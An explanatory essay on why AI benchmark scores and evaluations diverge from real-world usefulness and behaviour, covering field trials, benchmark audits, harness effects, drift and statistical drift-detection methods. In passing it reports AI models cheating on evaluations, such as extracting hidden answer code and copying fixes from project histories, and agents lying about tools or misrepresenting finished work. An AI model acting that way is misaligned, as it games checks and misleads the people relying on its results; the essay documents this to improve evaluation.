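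OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure could be much rarer than that. The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one real success, in a check the team ran after GPT-5.1's release. The check showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which that model introduced, before the release. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. This fits the team's forecast, but it is reassuring only if the audit rarely misses new misbehaviour.

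Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with three GPT-5-series models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That accuracy is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are old and most are very short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about 3% of the conversations in their sample consisted of a single greeting.

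The public version did much worse on the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. An outside group could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but would need newer data with more tool use to assess an agent.

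### Programmers who felt faster

Field trials come closer to measuring how useful a model's capabilities are, because they record what people accomplish with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, METR's trial of AI programming tools. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

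Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% saving and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers' mistake is an example of experience without useful feedback. They predicted how long tasks would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, so finishing 100 such tasks wouldn't necessarily have corrected their view of how much AI helped.

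The slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues think both features contributed to the slowdown, as did unreliable AI suggestions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of those suggestions. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

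A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

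METR believes the real time saving was larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

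METR's accounts of this evidence differ in emphasis. In its progress report for the month, METR (2026) wrote that the data suggested newer models cause "material acceleration", but in its post on the trial it called the data only very weak evidence of how large the increase was. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the progress report could easily be too confident. The direction of the change is plausible given what developers told METR, though the trial can't give a reliable figure for its size.

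### Code that passes the tests

A study that METR (2026) published in March compared benchmark scores with outcomes for the same pieces of work, which the developer trial didn't do. METR asked four maintainers of the projects concerned whether they would accept solutions that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 issues, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

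METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests wouldn't have been accepted.

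Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the automated tests don't check. Others broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the original problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

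The study also raised the possibility that benchmark scores were rising faster than usefulness, though five models are too few to settle the question. The adjusted acceptance rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Novices, patients and researchers

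AI models have outscored experts on written biology tests, raising concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the main set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

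With only nine successes, the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't have a very large effect when used by those people, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

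Participants often had trouble getting accurate answers that suited their task. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Unlike METR's programmers, these AI users seem to have noticed some of its limits. Perhaps failure was easier to see in the laboratory, where a procedure either worked or didn't.

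A medical trial separates the model's knowledge from people's use of it more clearly. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do. Some had help from one of three models, including GPT-4o, while a control group used any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations in which another model played the patient predicted this failure. Simulated users may therefore not be an adequate substitute for real people.

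Open-ended research has few fixed rules for success, so experts have to judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can have the programming skills that benchmarks measure and still fall short on judgement, even when it runs on a much newer model than those in the other trials.

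### When use goes beyond the tests

It is harder to find clear cases of people achieving more with a system than its capability tests suggested. This is partly because companies tend to reject models that score badly, and researchers rarely run an expensive trial of a job that a model has already failed. The shortage of known cases therefore doesn't show that tests seldom underestimate models.

Faulty scoring can make an evaluation underestimate what a system can do. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and they may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this problem in its study by asking maintainers to review some solutions that had failed the automated tests. The maintainers would have accepted a failed solution for only 1 of 27 issues, so strict tests don't seem to have caused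 much of an underestimate there, although the sample is small.

Tests that give an agent one task at a time may also miss what a person can do with several agents. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, they produced changes that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody timed a developer doing the same work, and the analysis doesn't compare output with a benchmark score.

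Use can also expose misbehaviour that nobody had looked for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that even after extensive testing, some failures inevitably appear only once a model receives the full range of real requests. She proposes using users' responses to find them. This wouldn't reveal every unexpected capability, since a user who gets help with something harmful has no reason to complain.

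### Why the results differ

The people using a system can lower or raise its performance. In the medical trial, much of the models' knowledge never made it into the participants' answers. But a skilled programmer can notice an agent's mistake and tell it to try again. The agents in METR's study of accepted code didn't have that help. A test of the model alone could therefore overestimate how well it will work for a worried patient, or underestimate how well it will work for a specialist.

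Real requirements are also less clearly defined than those in a test. The maintainers expected solutions to follow conventions that the automated tests didn't cover, and the developers in METR's first trial said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects. Test results are usually too optimistic for this reason. They can be too pessimistic when a benchmark counts only one exact result as correct but a customer would be happy with any of several.

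Elicitation can also make an evaluation understate or overstate what users can do with a model. Evaluators who use a poor harness will underestimate what experts can do, as happened in the first CyberSecEval 2 results for GPT-4 Turbo. But an evaluator who spends weeks improving the instructions may get far better results than a newcomer can, and the novices in the biology trial had only four hours of training in using the models.

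Trial results can also be out of date by the time they appear. Recruiting people, observing them and analysing the results takes months, and by then many users have moved to a newer model. The slowdown found in METR's first trial was already a doubtful guide to programming with AI when its second trial ended. The models in the biology trial are now more than a year old, so its results shouldn't reassure anyone about current ones. Running the latest models on the old benchmark can't replace a new trial unless the relation between score and outcome has stayed the same.

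Because these causes work in different directions, no standard discount will turn a test score into an estimate of usefulness. Halving a benchmark score would have been roughly right for the solutions that METR's maintainers reviewed. It would still have overestimated how well the public identified medical conditions using AI, and it has no clear meaning for time saved.

### Whether rankings carry over

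Someone choosing between models mostly needs to know which is better, so a test that overstated every model's usefulness equally could still help. METR says its study isn't an argument against using benchmarks to compare models, but the results suggest caution when scores are close. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. A company that cared about well-written code could reasonably have preferred Claude Opus 4 despite its lower score.

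Many machine-learning researchers have assumed that model rankings carry over from evaluations to real use because of a pattern called "accuracy on the line": models that do better on data like their training data generally also do better on unfamiliar data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an objection by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo. Suppose a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many patients with the condition in its training data already have a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it, so the model can score well by looking for the tube. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A model that relied more on the tube could score higher on the original data but do worse in a clinic.

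Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that a benchmark can't test whether models rely on misleading clues if it shows "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the new data. This pattern appears when misleading clues are absent or still work on the new data, so relying on them doesn't lower a model's score. They found this flaw in many commonly used image datasets, and found that misleading clues also matter in a large collection of online comments. Their work mostly concerns image recognition, so it doesn't show how often rankings of current AI agents change in use. It does show that agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence that a ranking will hold elsewhere, since both may reward the same shortcut. For coding agents, the shortcut might be to assume that the task description is complete, which works in most benchmarks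 but fails in many companies.

Sheahan and Carroll tested this more directly with the public version of deployment simulation. They ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 misbehaviours, first by how often it occurred on WildChat conversations and then by how often it occurred in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the main study, results on WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings carried over to some extent, but a buyer who relied on one such comparison would often have chosen the worse model.

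Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, the automated auditing tool, across 11 models. Both rankings come from tests, so the correlation doesn't show how well either matches behaviour in use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general differences in quality, even though Petri's designers built it to look for rarer and more serious misbehaviour.

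A test also becomes less useful for ranking when the models are close together. If r is the correlation between score and performance in use across all models, and a buyer considers only models whose scores vary u times as much as the whole group's, the correlation among those models is about:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that the relation is linear with constant scatter. If r is 0.8 across the full range of models and the leading models' scores vary a quarter as much, the correlation among the leaders is only about 0.32. A benchmark that helps a buyer rule out the weakest models can therefore be of little help in choosing among the top three. At that stage, the buyer would learn more by trying each model on a sample of the company's own work and asking the people who will use the results to judge them without knowing which model produced them.

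## How an evaluation comes apart from real conditions over time

Drift is a difference between evaluation conditions and conditions of use that grows after the evaluation is designed, as opposed to a mismatch that existed from the start. The AI Security Institute built its simulated corporate network without active defenders, so the network differed from a real company's from the start. Drift would occur if companies improved their defences over the next two years and the simulated network stayed the same.

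Readers can correct for a constant mismatch, for example by halving every score if maintainers always accept about half of the code that passes. Drift makes that correction outdated. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the share of incapable systems that passed rose from 10% to 40%. After that rise, someone who had carefully measured the 10% would have been as wrong as someone who had guessed it.

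A starting mismatch and later drift are easy to confuse when test results and results in use are far apart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's lowest estimate of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June, was 11.3 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps are large and widening every month. A starting mismatch could explain the full size of the gap, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear-cut scoring, while work inside a company is messier. To argue that the gap is widening, Naam compares OpenAI's figures with forecasts that extend METR's chart, but those forecasts may have been too high. To show drift, he would need test results and results in use for the same models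 at several dates.

### The mix of work changes

An agent's overall success rate depends on how common each type of work is, so it can change even if the agent stays the same. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. If a team gave its agents 60% monitoring tasks and 40% coding tasks of this kind, they would succeed 57% of the time. If the team later switched to 20% monitoring and 80% coding, the rate would fall to 36%, but a benchmark with the original mix would still show 57%.

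AI use can spread quickly within a field. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it. But an evaluator who sampled mathematicians' requests in April would have reached only a small group of early users, and there is no reason to expect those who started later to ask for the same things.

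This kind of drift can bias a reader in either direction. If people give agents easy jobs first and harder ones as they come to trust them, an old test will overstate how well agents do at their current work. If people instead learn which jobs to keep for themselves, the test will understate how well agents do. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October. The mix of work could easily have changed too, but spending alone doesn't show that it did.

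### The system around the model changes

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 its publisher tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the scores on the same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
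| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the harnesses differ by 36 percentage points. In the Standard harness, the model must select which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

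OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it had a reasonable argument for the settings, since ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both use them. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its Standard harness, because a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models makes the models easier to compare.

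Two scores from the same day show how large drift could become if developers keep improving the software around their models while a test keeps its old harness. The scores aren't an example of drift, because nothing had time to change. A test with an outdated harness would measure a system that few customers use, and would understate what customers can do with the system they have. A test with a more elaborate harness than customers have would overstate it.

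Readers can also mistake a change of harness for progress. After Astra's release, a widely shared comparison put its score of 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the increase there was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, but anyone who extrapolated from the mismatched scores would have predicted much faster progress.

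### People and organisations adapt

The people and systems around a model change in response to it. Programmers learn to give an agent better instructions and to check its work where it usually goes wrong, so a test of the model alone will increasingly understate what programmer and agent achieve together. An old test of cyber attacks will overstate the danger if defenders have adapted faster than attackers, and understate it if attackers have moved faster in finding better ways to use the same model.

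An evaluation can itself cause this change. After the AI Security Institute published its Mythos results, ministers urged companies to strengthen their security. If many did, the result became a less accurate guide to the damage the model could do, even though the institute's finding about its simulated network remained correct.

According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, late in 2026 the US government and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) after advances in cryptography and cyber security. As organisations switch, a simulated network that still uses the older encryption would represent only those that haven't. This push shows that defenders respond to new capabilities, but nobody appears to have measured how much such responses have changed the accuracy of any particular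 evaluation.

Evaluators' assumption that a test stays separate from its surroundings also failed in 2026, when several tests that were meant to be isolated reached real organisations. One of these tests led to the Hugging Face attack that Christiano (2026) discusses in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

### The test itself decays

A test can get worse while real work stays the same, because models learn its answers or because its faults start to matter more. Three audits published in 2026 show how common the faults are. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different shares of each benchmark:

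| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | Flaws in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer coding tasks) | All 731 public tasks with an automated filter, then 286 suspect ones in detail | About 30% of the 731 broken |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% |

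In the first audit, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each problem that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that weren't in the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that got no credit for any of them could score at most about 84%. The median forecast for 2025 was above that limit, so forecasters may have seemed too optimistic about AI partly because they trusted the benchmark too much.

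These flaws had been there from the start, but they mattered more as models improved. If no model can pass any of the 82 flawed problems, those problems account for about a third of the failures of a model that scores 50%. At 80.9%, the best score at the end of 2025, they account for about six in seven, so the score barely measures what the model can't do.

Leaked answers raise scores instead. The problems come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the option from the project's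 release notes. A leak can get worse with each new model, so it is a clearer case of drift than a test that was always too strict.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but had withdrawn the recommendation by early July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 34.1% broken. Some tests were too lenient, which raises scores, but most of the faults would cause correct work to fail. If models always failed the tasks with those faults, none could score much above 75%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some tasks whose tests would normally reject a correct solution.

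Copying explains some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This implies that the model could still solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, though it may have remembered some of those fixes from training.

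Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, which protects them from leaks but lets fewer people spot mistakes. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The models of 2025 would probably also have scored higher on a corrected set, which would have made the almost perfect median forecast for that year too low.

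Auditors tend to look for faults in tasks that a model fails, which is efficient but mostly finds tests that are too strict. OpenAI's first audit left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it couldn't have found a task that models passed with bad code. The faults an audit finds can therefore make a benchmark look biased against models even if the unaudited part is biased in their favour.

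### Too few hard tasks

A test also stops giving reliable measurements when models can do nearly all of its tasks. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a model's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of one hour, the suite has many shorter and longer tasks to locate that point. If it falls to 50% beyond 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on those five tasks, and one more success among them raises the success rate there by 20 percentage points. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

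With so few long tasks, the treatment of a handful of attempts can determine the result. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
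- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and the lowest is less than two days. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model will do the job they gave it. But this may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the work properly. Discarding attempts that involved cheating would be fair only if the model cheated as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

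METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably reasonable, but a conclusion that relies on the trend can't also be new evidence for it. People who forecast time horizons have a related problem. Cotra's prediction that the longest horizon METR reported in 2026 would be 24 hours is more than twice the first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and about a third of the second.

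METR had already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. It published a newer set of measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results on these capabilities and describe the capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour ceiling therefore applies to the older suite, but most of the time horizons readers have seen come from that suite.

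### Developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. A benchmark score is informative because it usually correlates with wider ability. If a developer raises the score without improving that ability, readers will overestimate the model's ability.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability even if the model was never trained on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with an 80% chance of passing any given task, and runs each version once on an 89-task benchmark such as Terminal-Bench. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 86.5% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, it will be about 6.5 points too high on average, even though every run was done properly. Running the chosen version again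 and reporting only the new score would remove this bias.

Developers have more reason to optimize for a test once everyone reports scores on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores in their model cards in 2025, and describes this as the benchmark becoming an industry standard. Publishing the scores doesn't show that any of these companies trained for the benchmark, but it gave competitors a public number to beat.

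The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's chart measures exactly what developers are already working on, so progress on it may not carry over to other work. The post doesn't accuse developers of trying to influence the chart. Many of the tasks that determined the leading models' time horizons were cyber security contests and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly said that it was improving its Codex models at such work. When the post appeared, only 14 tasks were in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

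Training and testing can favour the same kinds of work even if nobody intends it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when software can check the answer, and benchmark designers also prefer tasks that software can check. METR's November update included work that software can't easily check. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

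Developers who aim at a test can improve their product as well as their score. This would happen if a benchmark were a good sample of the repairs that companies need and a developer trained on similar repairs. The danger is greatest when it is easy to raise the score in ways that don't make the product more useful, such as learning how the test's automatic checks work. A more realistic test gives developers fewer ways to do that, but it can't protect against luck or leaked answers.

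### Whether a saturated test has drifted

XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) report in *OSWORLD 2.0* that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the current version of OSWorld, the original test of simple computer use, but completes 20.6% of the tasks in their new test. The median task in the old test takes a person two minutes, compared with about 1.6 hours in the new one. New emails can arrive there while the agent works, and some tasks can't be finished unless it asks the user a question.

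Whether the old test has drifted from real conditions depends on what people used agents for when it came out. If they mostly asked for two-minute jobs then and ask for longer ones now, it has drifted. If office work always took hours, the test was always too narrow, and high scores only made this more obvious. XLANG Lab and collaborators mostly argue that it was always too narrow. On that view, the old test has served its purpose, which was to find out whether agents could operate ordinary software for a few steps. It can still show whether a small, cheap model can do the same, or whether an update has broken something.

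Neither the earlier score of 83.5% nor the new score of 20.6% shows what share of real computer work agents can do. About 90% of the tasks behind the new score came from a small group of trained annotators, who often learned about a field from tutorials and by trying out its software. Only a small fraction came from interviews with experts. The new score also counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, and with partial credit the same agent scores 54.8%.

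Some designers try to delay the next saturation by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that is still open. But once someone publishes a solution, it can enter the training data of later models, so only attempts made before publication rule out memorisation.

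### Whether a correction breaks the series

Leaving a faulty test unchanged misleads readers about the latest models, but fixing it may mislead them about the trend. METR (2026) faced this choice in January, when it moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and changed the software that ran the tests. Although the models themselves had not changed, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

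METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite, so readers can follow one consistent series instead of joining new results to old ones. Epoch AI re-scored a selection of older models on the corrected version of FrontierMath and kept the first version available. But a correction breaks the series if the evaluator can't retest any old models, for instance because their developers have withdrawn them, so a jump in scores could come from either the models or the test.

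Even a consistent series depends on the choice of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The check didn't cover changes to the set of tasks. When METR revised that set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a change of 18%.

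Each doubling of task length doesn't add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When an evaluator adds longer tasks, nobody knows in advance how much harder each doubling will be.

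Time horizons that double every 109 days grow about tenfold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about seventeenfold. Someone who forecast the coming year just before METR's revision and again just after it could have reached very different views, even if no AI system had improved in between.

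## Methods for detecting drift

To check a test for drift, an evaluator compares its tasks with a recent sample of tasks from actual use. The two will nearly always differ, so the evaluator must also check whether the difference changes the conclusion people drew from the test. If users start writing longer requests but an agent handles long and short ones equally well, its old score still applies.

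Suppose a company's agent does three types of programming work, and a test of 100 tasks covers all three:

| Type of work | Share of test | Share of use | Success in the test | Share of use ÷ share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0.67 |
| New features | 30% | 35% | 50% | 1.17 |
| Changes across several systems | 10% | 25% | 20% | 2.5 |

The agent scores 65% on the test.

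### Comparing the mix of work

The population stability index adds up the differences between the two mixes:

PSI = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is a type's share of the test and qₖ is its share of use. The three types contribute 0.081, 0.008 and 0.137, for a total of about 0.23. Banks use the index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in their older data. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate a minor change and values above 0.25 a major one, so 0.23 is a moderate change.

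The rule of thumb ignores sample size. Even if two samples of n and m tasks come from the same mix of K types, the index will average about (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With 100 tasks in each sample, that is 0.04 for three types but about 0.4 for 20. An evaluator who sorted the tasks into more types could therefore find a "major" change where there was none.

The index also leaves out how well the agent does each type of work. Reweighting accounts for this by averaging the success rates, weighted by each type's share of use, which lowers the score from 65% to 54.5%. If the agent had been best at changes across several systems and worst at bug fixes, the index would have been the same, but reweighting would have raised the score by 10.5 points.

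Reweighting makes the result depend more on the rarest tasks in the test. One more success among the ten tasks that span several systems would raise the ordinary score by one point and the reweighted score by 2.5. The reweighted score has a margin of error from chance of about 10 points either way. The 10.5-point fall from the ordinary score to the reweighted score is more certain, with a margin of about four points, because both scores use the same results.

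A bigger problem is that reweighting assumes that, for each type of work, the agent succeeds as often in use as in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes this assumption in the model it uses to estimate deployment-weighted scores. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses a similar method to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one, without running any of the new code.

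Suppose the company's bugs and features have become harder, and the agent now succeeds at 70% of the bug fixes and 40% of the features. Its real success rate is 47%, but reweighting still gives 54.5%. If the work had become this much harder while the mix stayed the same, the real rate would have fallen to 56%, but the index would be zero and reweighting would leave the score at 65%.

Sorting test cases into better types can help detect drift. In Stanford HAI's collapsed-lung example, reweighting by diagnosis alone wouldn't reveal that a model relied on chest tubes, but also reweighting by whether the patient had a tube could, as long as the test included untreated patients. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) sorts questions by topic, purpose and form, and finds that benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, while users want broader, more practical knowledge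 and structured explanations.

Reweighting cannot make up for a type of work that the test lacks. *TerminalWorld* reports that Terminal-Bench has very few tasks on cloud infrastructure, which is routine work for many developers. For a company that mostly does such work, the reweighted score would depend on a handful of results.

### Training a classifier to find differences

A classifier two-sample test can find differences that nobody thought to list as types. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied the method under that name and traced the idea to work by Friedman in 2003. It has five steps:

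1. Label the test tasks 0 and an equal number of tasks from use 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Calculate how often a classifier that guessed would do at least as well.

If the two samples come from the same source, accuracy should stay near 50%. In the company's case, a classifier that knows only the type of work can reach 60%, by answering "test" for bug fixes and "use" for everything else. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a difference:

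power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds one half, n is the number of held-out tasks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a 5% false alarm rate, z is 1.645. If the evaluator uses 100 tasks from each source and holds out half of them, the chance is about 64%. Raising it to 80% would take about 150 held-out tasks, and the test has too few tasks to supply them.

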